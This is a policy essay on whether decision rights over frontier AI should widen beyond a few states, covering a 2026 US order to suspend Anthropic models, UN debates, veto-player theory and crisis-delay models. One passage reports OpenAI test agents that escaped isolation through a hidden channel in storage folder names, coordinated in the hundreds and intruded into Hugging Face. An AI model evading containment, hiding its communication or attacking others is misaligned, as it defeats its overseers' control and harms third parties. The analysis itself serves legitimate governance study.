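# Safety objections to widening decision rights over frontier AI

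## Who decides about frontier AI now, and what the safety objection says

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and only those two countries' governments have much practical power over what the companies do. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital in Lisbon repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, but the Portuguese government has no say in whether the company releases it. Portugal is an excluded state, meaning one that is affected by frontier AI but has no recognised power over it. Most states are in the same position, and many now want a share in the decisions.

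The safety objection to widening decision rights is that a wider circle would be more dangerous. If more governments could block a decision, the response to a crisis would slow down, and if more of them had access to the systems or understood how to build them, dangerous capabilities would spread. People who make this objection often add that excluded states have a fair complaint and should be compensated with money or access to AI services, but not given a part in the decisions. The strength of the objection depends a good deal on what kind of say those states would get.

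### What a say can consist of

A decision right is a recognised power to affect whether, when or how a company trains, releases, restricts or shuts down a frontier system. Such rights differ greatly in strength. From the weakest to the strongest, they form a ladder:

1. Being told. The holder receives notice of a decision or an accident, possibly after the event.
2. Being heard. The holder can give its opinion before others decide, and they have to receive it, though they may ignore it.
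3. Inspecting. The holder can test a system or examine a company's records and form its own judgement.
4. Voting. The holder's choice counts towards the outcome, but the others can outvote it.
5. Stopping. The holder can halt a system or an activity that is already under way.
6. Vetoing. The others cannot act until the holder agrees.

The order of the top two rungs, the right to proceed and the right to stop, is open to argument. The right to proceed is the power to allow or refuse training or release, while the right to stop applies once the system is running. One reason to rank the right to proceed higher is that its holder can block a system by doing nothing, whereas whoever stops a running system has to act and then answer for it. Still, a state able to switch off a running model might well think itself the stronger party.

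The debate also tends to conflate voting, access to information, and technical knowledge. A member of a hospital's ethics board can vote to suspend a drug trial based on a safety report without being able to make the drug. For frontier AI, information would include what a model can do, which tests it failed, and what accidents it has caused. Technical knowledge means the ability to build or run the system. Its most compact form is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who copies them has the system.

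The right to vote on a model's release cannot be completely separated from access to information about the model. A government needs some information to vote well, and an inspector skilled enough to judge a safeguard will learn something about how to defeat it. But these are questions of degree, and a vote on release does not necessarily give a government the means to build a model.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

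Discussions of what the leading states might offer other states draw a similar distinction, between benefit sharing and power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others money, access or resources from AI, but no power over decisions. Power sharing changes the balance of power between the giver and the receiver, most obviously by handing over decision rights, but also through offensive technology or unsupervised use of the strongest models. Compensation is benefit sharing meant to make up for leaving others out of decisions or exposing them to risk.

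The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry in practice. An annual grant that the giver can cancel is plainly a benefit, but a permanent, irrevocable share of the AI industry's profits, large enough to pay for an army or a rival laboratory, is a form of power. How much power an AI service gives the receiver depends largely on the form of access. A company that lets a foreign agency use a model over the internet can watch what the agency does with it, slow it down, or cut it off within the hour, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights. Supervised access to a model that finds software flaws can help hospitals, but even this changes what the receiving state's intelligence services can do. A "seat at the table" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean an invitation to suggest test questions, which is a courtesy, or a vote on the release of the next model, which is a share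 of power.

One rough test is what the receiver still has the day after the giver changes its mind. A European agency faced this test in June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, built a family of models that were unusually good at finding flaws in software. After one of these, Mythos Preview, identified thousands of vulnerabilities, the company limited it to roughly 200 organisations under a programme called Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The US government was among the 200. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 to a restricted group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public.

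At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no practical way to serve only Americans, so it took both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

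The officials' letter cited national security but gave no details. As far as Anthropic could tell, they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis reconstructs the government's side from press reports. Amazon, and reportedly others, had flagged a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and senior officials considered the problem serious enough to want the model withdrawn. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily for all users, and the matter ended in a ninety-minute ultimatum. Christakis criticizes the government for not consulting or notifying its allies.

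Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. The demonstration it had seen consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

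The company had an obvious commercial interest in this version of events, but one point in it has some support from the other side. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

Oddly, the order concerned a jailbreak but applied only to foreign nationals, so it covered a French or British defender of critical infrastructure but not an American criminal. Christakis thinks it took this form because export control was the legal tool available. US export law covers the release of controlled technology to a foreign person, even on American soil, but offers no clear basis for stopping an American from using an American model at home. To use emergency economic powers, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial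 part from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to direct production and is poorly suited to forbidding a product. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine.

He offers this as a first reading, based partly on press accounts of what officials wanted. If it is right, even the government with the most power over frontier AI had no regular legal right to stop a model, and improvised one.

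ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Glasswing before the order but learned afterwards that it would get no access. Two American firms, the industrial-security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview. The directive apparently did not settle which existing members could keep the preview, and The Next Web noted that it was unclear how Anthropic was deciding. A private company was therefore making part of the decision about who could use a tool of national-security importance.

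The US government restored access in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes, but Fable 5 remained barred. On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more widely with the US government. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI also received a request to restrict its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

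On the ladder, Anthropic had the right to proceed with a release and used it. The US government exercised a right to stop, which became a veto because the company could not restore access until the Commerce Department agreed. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, had inspected Fable 5 by helping to probe its safeguards before the launch, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that this gave Britain a voice on 12 June. ENISA had been promised a benefit but had no place on the ladder, and nobody voted.

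The case also separates four things that are conflated in the debate: authority over a model, possession of its weights, use of it, and knowledge of how to build it. The Commerce Department did not need the weights to stop the models. Cisco could use Mythos Preview without having any say over it. Anthropic's foreign engineers presumably knew a good deal about how to build such systems, but the order shut them out along with everyone else.

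Someone who favours leaving these decisions to a small group can point out that the models were down the same day the government acted. A critic will answer that the government acted in a hurry, in secret, and on evidence that some of its own officials later doubted. Both descriptions are accurate, but we can't tell from this case alone whether a larger group would have made a better decision or just taken longer.

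### The demand for a wider say

A European Commission spokesperson said that the affair illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, and French presidential hopefuls from left to right said much the same. Sovereignty in this sense means owning frontier models, or at least depending less on other people's. Most states could not realistically pursue that goal. A different response is to ask for a share in decisions over models that others own.

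In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The forum gives states a chance to be heard, but it makes no binding decisions.

The demand grew at the UN debates in New York that September. The Bangladeshi foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the general debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from just five in the debate four years earlier. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) collects the main speeches. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, warned of dependence on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere".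 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted developing nations to have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change. Outlook India reported that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked Global South states to use their existing platforms to keep their concerns from slipping down the agenda.

The count of 128 measures interest, not support for any particular institution. In the passages that the press reported, the speakers ask to be heard and to help write the rules, and none claims a veto over an American training run or asks for model weights. An objection to vetoes and shared weights may therefore not address much of what these states are requesting.

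The most concrete proposal that month was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from a group led by Finland and Norway. Twenty countries and the European Union signed it. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* lists Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among them. The signatories want AI to stay under human control, and they are exploring an international institution that could set standards and verify that developers meet them. The Call does not create that institution. Members of a body with those powers would have the right to inspect and probably some vote on standards, but whether it could stop anything is still open. Guterres welcomed the initiative. India did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, so the proposed institution lacks the two countries where the frontier companies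 are, the United States and China.

### The American refusal and the exchange with China

The US government has rejected centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, opposed any such control at the Security Council session on AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also addressed. President Trump told the UN that the dangers of AI, like those of climate change, were vastly overblown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI). At home, he obtained a voluntary accord in which the large AI companies pledged internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards.

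The US government has, however, been willing to talk with China. Officials of the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to a spokesman for China's commerce ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would be in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and gave the same month, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

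Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but their talks produced little that outsiders can check. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Xinhua's more general wording, reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, is that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

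The dialogue itself is even harder to trace. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave 27 November as the confirmed date. Yet in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the summit. The governments have also not published answers to the questions an investor raised before the summit in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* about what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash?) and who would be at each end of the line.

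Even so, two governments that regard each other as rivals in AI were prepared to grant each other the right to be told about incidents, which is the lowest rung of the ladder. They evidently did not think this required them to share a vote or any model weights. Other states have no place in the incident channel, and China courts them separately with its proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation.

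### The objection in premises

The American refusal and the safety objection lead to similar policies, but they are different arguments. A president who thinks the dangers overblown has little reason to fear that wider participation would let them loose. The safety objection starts from the opposite belief, that frontier AI is dangerous enough for the number of hands on it to matter, and someone who wants strict regulation can hold it quite consistently. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

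1. Each additional veto holder, that is, each party without whose agreement the others cannot act, makes decisions slower, and in a crisis delay can be disastrous.
2. Each additional party with access to a system, or to sensitive information about it, is another place from which it can leak.
3. If new members receive enough technical knowledge to judge well, they also receive some of what they need to build dangerous systems, and so does anyone who learns from them.
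4. Some of the states that gained decision rights would misuse them, against their own populations or against rivals.
5. Therefore those who now decide should not widen the circle.
6. They should compensate the excluded states instead.

Each of the first four premises has some merit. UN talks on the conduct of states in cyberspace began in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, although writing norms is slower than answering an emergency, so this is weak evidence of how fast a standing body could act. Leaks have happened even within a small circle, as when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview in April 2026. The premise about knowledge concerns diffusion, the spread of a capability to parties that did not have it, whether by leak, theft, transfer or independent rediscovery. The premise about misuse, unlike the others, requires only a government with bad aims, not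 an accident.

But the premises apply to different forms of participation. Delay comes mainly from vetoes, and a government that is only notified of an incident delays no one. Leaks come from access, and diffusion comes from knowledge or the weights, which a state could lack and still have a vote. The conclusion that the group of decision-makers should not widen at all therefore assumes that every decision right worth having carries some of these dangers, and that keeping the group small does not create dangers on the same scale. The final step, from exclusion to compensation, also assumes that the excluded states can rely on what the others promise them, and that compensation would do for them what a say would have done.

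## Whether more veto holders slow the response to a crisis

There is a strong case for the safety objection's first premise, that more veto holders slow the response to a crisis. An AI crisis can grow within hours, and inaction does harm while it grows. If every member of a council must agree before anyone acts, the council moves only as fast as its slowest member and does no more than its most reluctant member will tolerate. Adding a member cannot make the existing ones quicker or more willing to act, so at best it leaves the response unchanged. If the new member is slower or more reluctant than the rest, the council may lose the hours in which someone could have contained the damage.

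Crises of this kind do move fast. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which retells the published investigations, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one found that it could leave messages in the names of shared storage folders. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had exchanged over a thousand messages this way. About 1,200 agents eventually used the channel, and some 700 of them took part in an intrusion that lasted several days. A council that needed a week to agree to shut the agents down would have acted after the intrusion was over.

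### What a veto takes away

There is a proof for the part of the argument that concerns reluctance. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared national governments by counting their "veto players", his term for veto holders. Write W₁ for all the policies that the first player prefers to the present one, W₂ for those that the second prefers, and so on. With n veto players, the changes that can pass are those that lie in every one of these sets:

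W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

Tsebelis calls this overlap the winset of the status quo. Each new veto player adds another set that any change must fall within, so the range of possible changes either shrinks or stays the same.

Adding veto holders can block every response to a crisis, even when all of them want to act. For example, a misbehaving model could be slowed down, suspended for foreign customers, or suspended for everyone. One government might prefer any of these to doing nothing. A second would reject the suspension for foreign customers because its own citizens would lose access. A third, whose hospitals run on the model, would accept only the slowdown. If a fourth then joined and considered anything short of full suspension useless, no option would be acceptable to all four.

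However, the theorem concerns only which changes can pass, not how long they take, and it allows for a new player to make no difference. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) worked out when this happens, assuming that each player prefers whatever is nearer to its own ideal. If the newcomer's position falls among those of the existing players, they "absorb" it, because it also prefers any change that all of them prefer. If the American and Chinese governments were at the two ends of a single scale from lax to strict, Brazil could be anywhere between them without its veto blocking anything they had agreed on. With several issues at stake, a state is less likely to fall between two others, so a council whose members already cover a wide range of opinion would absorb more newcomers than a council of two. The distance between players also matters, since two players far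 apart can leave less room for change than five who nearly agree.

Tsebelis took no side on whether easy change is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. But he pointed out that a political system needs to be decisive when failing to decide would lead to something worse than the status quo, and an attack in progress is such a case.

Some of the people who want the strictest international control of AI have also preferred to have few decision-makers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States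 and China as its only initial members. The main reason is that no AI agreement would work without these two powers. But Scher and colleagues add that the agreement stays most responsive and flexible if few parties have to consent to changes. States with significant power or particular leverage over AI development might join the council later, and the wider coalition would include as many countries as possible.

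Responsiveness matters a good deal in this scheme. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run just under the limit would in two years produce a model that takes roughly nine times as much computation to train today. If the council could not agree on a lower limit, the existing one would remain in force but gradually stop restricting anything.

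### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

When fewer people hold a veto, a decision can hurt more people without their consent. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed this risk against the effort of reaching agreement in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), whose sixth chapter is online as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The external cost is the harm that person expects from decisions others make against their interests. It falls as more members must agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because nobody willingly consents to harm they can prevent. But the decision cost, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, rises. If k is the number who must agree, C(k) the external cost and D(k) the decision cost, the best rule is the k that minimizes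 C(k) + D(k). If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock conclude in the next chapter, Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*.

Decision costs rise faster near unanimity, though. When a proposal needs only some of the members, its supporters can turn to someone else if one member demands too much. Near unanimity, they need almost everyone's consent, so each member can hold out for concessions worth up to the whole value of the agreement.

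A later chapter, Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, uses an example from town planning. Some municipalities allow an exception to the zoning plan unless a fifth of the neighbouring owners protest. Winning over four fifths of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them, since even a stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation if he doubts that enough others will join his protest.

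So the theory supports the objection to a council on which everybody has a veto, but it does not support keeping the group small in all circumstances. Buchanan and Tullock propose that a group should take in outsiders as long as the harm from spillovers across its boundary outweighs the extra effort of deciding with more members. They generally favour small units for this reason, and would leave much to the town or the household. But the damage from a frontier system can cross every border, so by their test many states have a claim to be included, and the question becomes how much effort it would take to decide with them.

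### An illustrative model of delay

A simple calculation illustrates one drawback of adding veto holders, the time spent waiting for their replies. Its inputs are assumptions, not estimates. A council asks n states at the same moment whether to suspend an AI system. Each replies independently, after a random time that averages T. The times follow an exponential distribution, so if a state has not replied after a day, the expected further wait is still T.

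With n states still to answer, the first reply arrives after T/n on average. That leaves n − 1 states, and the next reply takes a further T/(n − 1). The average wait for k replies is therefore

T/n + T/(n − 1) + … + T/(n − k + 1) = T(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ),

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and H₀ = 0. The table takes T as 24 hours. Its last column adds refusal: each state, again independently, objects with a probability of 5%.

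| States | Rule | Must agree | Average wait for that many replies | Chance that enough agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | unanimity | 2 | 36 hours | 90% |
| 15 | unanimity | 15 | 80 hours | 46% |
| 193 | unanimity | 193 | 140 hours | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 15 | two thirds | 10 | 25 hours | over 99.9% |
| 193 | two thirds | 129 | 26 hours | over 99.9% |
| 15 | simple majority | 8 | 17 hours | over 99.9% |
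| 193 | simple majority | 97 | 17 hours | over 99.9% |

Expanding a council from 15 states to all 193 members of the United Nations adds about 60 hours to the wait for a decision under unanimity and makes no practical difference under majority rule. Most of the wait under unanimity comes from the last few replies. The last state to reply adds 24 hours, the one before it 12, and the one before that 8. With 193 states, a council that can act without the ten slowest cuts the wait from 140 hours to 70.

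The difference between unanimity and majority rule grows when governments can refuse. Even if each government has only a 5% chance of objecting, which is low, a council of 15 that requires unanimity would fail to act more often than it succeeded, and a council of 193 would almost never act. A council that requires only a majority can still act despite that many refusals. With these numbers, it would wait between one and two hours longer because some of the early replies would be objections.

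The two states in the first row, which must both agree, take about twice as long on average as a majority of 193. In practice the American and Chinese governments would probably keep something like a veto whatever a treaty provided, because the data centres are on their territory. If a suspension needed the consent of both, plus a majority of all 193 states, the average wait would be about 38 hours, compared with 36 for the two alone, because the majority has usually formed by the time the slower of the two replies. On these assumptions, the voting rule affects the wait far more than the number of states does. Giving 191 more states a vote adds less than two hours, while giving them vetoes adds more than four days.

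### What the model leaves out

The states in this calculation answer yes or no to a fixed question, but real governments would propose amendments, which would have to be negotiated. Buchanan and Tullock point out that even under majority rule a larger group needs more effort to reach a decision, since a majority of 1,000 people requires 501 assents and a majority of 100 requires only 51. The identical 17 hours in the table therefore understate the larger body's response time, perhaps by a wide margin if governments disagree about what has happened.

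The fixed 5% makes unanimity look better than it is, because a state that knows its consent is indispensable has a reason to withhold it until others offer money or a concession on an unrelated dispute. Under majority rule, the same state would risk the others going ahead without it.

Voting in blocs would make unanimity easier to reach but a majority less certain. If the 193 states voted as ten blocs, each with a 5% chance of refusing, a proposal that needed unanimity would pass about 60% of the time, because there would be ten independent chances of a refusal instead of 193. A proposal that needed only a majority would no longer be nearly certain to pass, because one bloc with half the votes could block it alone.

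The 24 hours could also change. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together to one. They would therefore have some of the most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. Other fields have prepared better. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate definitions during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified scenarios.

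If such preparation cut the average reply time from 24 hours to two, unanimity among 15 states would take less than seven hours, well under half the time an unprepared majority would need. A single objection would still block the decision. A body can also grant emergency powers in advance, so that no vote is needed during the crisis.

### The record of existing organisations

The European Union changed its voting rule in 1987 without changing its membership, so the years before and after make a useful comparison. Until then its governments had in practice decided by unanimity, even where the treaties allowed a qualified majority. The Single European Act ended that practice, and Tsebelis notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. The governments had also committed themselves to building that market, so the voting rule was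 probably not the only cause. Thomas Sommerer and his co-authors (2021) similarly found that international organisations with majority voting tended to produce more decisions. But producing more decisions does not necessarily mean responding faster to an emergency.

Research on emergencies is scarcer. Hardt (2014), in *Time to react*, studied how quickly four regional organisations responded to armed conflicts. She collected data on 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009, and interviewed 50 of the ambassadors who authorise them. She measured response time from when a host government or the UN called for an intervention to when the operation started on the ground. According to Michael Snyder's review, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (Global Observatory, 2014), the African Union was the fastest, averaging 3.8 months, and the much richer European Union was the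 slowest, averaging six. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States were in between.

The number of veto holders does not explain this order. The OSCE has had more than fifty participating states since the early 1990s, and any of them can block a mission because it decides by consensus. Yet it was quicker than the European Union, which had at most 27 members in those years. According to Hardt, diplomats agree faster where they know each other and can talk off the record. In the African Union they did much of the substantive work in corridors and at dinners, while their colleagues in Brussels sat through one formal meeting after another.

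In one of her cases, Serbia threatened to use its veto to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The Serbian ambassador had made friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch. She argued with her own government to keep the mission, and it gave way.

Snyder finds the book's conclusions more convincing than its methods, and he has a point. Hardt did not control for the type of operation, although governments surely find it easier to approve a handful of civilian advisers than an armed force. The fastest deployment is also not always the best, for example if some of the soldiers arrive without rifles. And four organisations are too few to separate the effect of friendship from that of other differences between them. The figures do show that an organisation with many veto holders need not be the slowest. Still, even the African Union needed almost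 four months. Sending troops takes longer than ordering a company to switch off a server, but an organisation that works this way is unlikely to handle an AI emergency without a good deal of preparation.

Defenders of the objection more often cite the UN Security Council. It has fifteen members, a resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council condemned the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the attack, but Russia vetoed it. The Council had five veto holders both times, but in 2022 one of them was the invader. The two cases fit Tsebelis's finding about the distance between players better than they fit a simple count of veto holders.

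The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly, a step that no permanent member can veto. On 2 March, 141 of the 193 member states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. The Assembly is thirteen times the size of the Council, yet within a week it had made a demand that the Council could not. Russia ignored it. A quick majority vote achieves little if whoever controls the troops, or the data centre, does not comply, and calculations of waiting times cannot capture this weakness in the case for majority rule.

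That weakness helps explain why Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China. Their two-member council can meet at short notice, but it could deadlock in the same way. In a frontier AI crisis, the system at fault will most likely belong to an American or Chinese company, so one of the two veto holders will have an interest in the outcome and the other will be its main rival.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note about a joint project to build AI that could do nearly all economically useful work, proposes weighted voting to address this problem. It lists the danger of stalemate in the Security Council among the reasons to avoid a project led by the UN. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and a simple majority would settle most questions, partly for the sake of speed. Major decisions, such as deploying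 a system or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding states. The United States could block these decisions alone. The other founders would have a real say in them but no individual vetoes, since it would take four of them to block a decision unless a smaller group held enough votes.

States may not accept such rules. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the voting rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decision-making by consensus. That trend is a difficulty for proposals that would include more states and rely on majority voting to keep decisions quick. If more states can be included only by requiring all of them to consent, the premise about delay is largely right.

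### Delay under narrow control

A small group can act quickly, as the US government did when it forced two Anthropic models offline within hours in June 2026. Vetoes slow the decision, but it also takes time to notice a crisis and trace its source beforehand, and to carry out the decision afterward. Defenders of broader decision rights reply that narrow control can make noticing and tracing a crisis slower, because few people see the evidence and those who do may be in no hurry to share it.

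The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. That was a week after the attack ended, even though no foreign government held a veto over OpenAI's response. In the illustrative model, obtaining 193 replies takes less than six days.

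The comparison is a little unfair, because a council could not have started voting until the same discovery had been made. More veto holders would not have traced the agents any sooner, but inspectors with access to OpenAI's records might have, especially if they had also been in touch with Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The reply therefore supports wider rights to notice and inspection, but gives little support to the right to veto.

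A second case concerns only notice. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told Australia about a June intrusion that the company had learned of in August, at least ten days earlier. Until then, the Australian government could not use OpenAI's information to look for damage or warn anyone else, and telling the government sooner would not have required anyone's vote.

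## Why a veto over release differs from a veto over shutdown

Every council in the delay model voted on whether to suspend an AI system, and a veto in that vote keeps the system running. In a vote on whether to release a system, a veto keeps it off the market, and the extra days that would be so harmful during an attack give testers more time to find faults. The safety objection counts veto holders regardless of what they can block, so it treats a state that could delay a dangerous model's release as the same sort of hazard as a state that could prevent its shutdown.

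### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the group takes harmful steps too often. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, they will estimate the consequences differently, and the most optimistic one decides for the rest. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large tracts of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits before him, but it took only one person who thought a few could do little harm.

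Their model gives a step a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a particular harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a step has V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

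The curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can block a step. The most pessimistic party then decides, so the group misses beneficial steps too often. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council as a modern example, and point out that the mathematics is the same as in the original case, with the sign reversed.

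Frontier AI companies are closer to Austin's position than to the giantess's. Each can normally release its own model without asking the others, and a government that wants to intervene may have to improvise, as the US government did in June 2026. Limiting the number of decision-makers helps only a little if each can release a model alone.

### Five parties who are wrong one time in ten

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed groups whose members share a goal but judge imperfectly, and asked how many members should have to approve a project. The number required makes a large difference when, for example, five parties decide and each misjudges 10% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones, independently of the others.

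This example assumes five decision-makers, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe. If any one of them can release it, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Under majority rule, at least three must be wrong. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and four or five errors bring the total to 0.86%. Under unanimity, all five must be wrong, which happens once in 100,000 cases.

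| Number who must agree | A harmful step goes ahead | A beneficial step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 41% |

The table applies to shutdowns as well as releases, but its columns mean different things. For a release, the harmful step is releasing a dangerous system and the beneficial step is releasing a safe one, so requiring all five to agree blocks a safe system 41% of the time. For a shutdown, the beneficial step is switching off a dangerous system, so the same rule leaves that system running 41% of the time.

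A smaller council has the same problem in a milder form. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a 1985 paper on the two-party case, gives the chance of approval as p(2 − p) if either party may approve alone and p² if both must, where p is each party's chance of approving. If each party independently fails to approve a necessary shutdown 10% of the time, a council of the United States and China, each with a veto over shutdowns, would leave a dangerous system running 19% of the time. With five parties, any two of whom could order the shutdown, that would fall to about 0.05%.

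### Many consents to proceed, few to stop

Majority rule does well in both columns, and if the two kinds of error cost the same there would be no reason to depart from it. Sah and Stiglitz combine the costs in one number:

β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁

Here α is the share of proposed steps that are beneficial, z₁ is the gain from a beneficial step, and z₂ is the loss from a harmful one. The larger β is, the more members should have to agree. With 10% errors, a beneficial step is nine times as likely as a harmful one to win any given party's approval. Each vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds that the step is beneficial by nine, and each vote against divides them by nine. A step with k votes out of n should go ahead if

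9²ᵏ⁻ⁿ ≥ β

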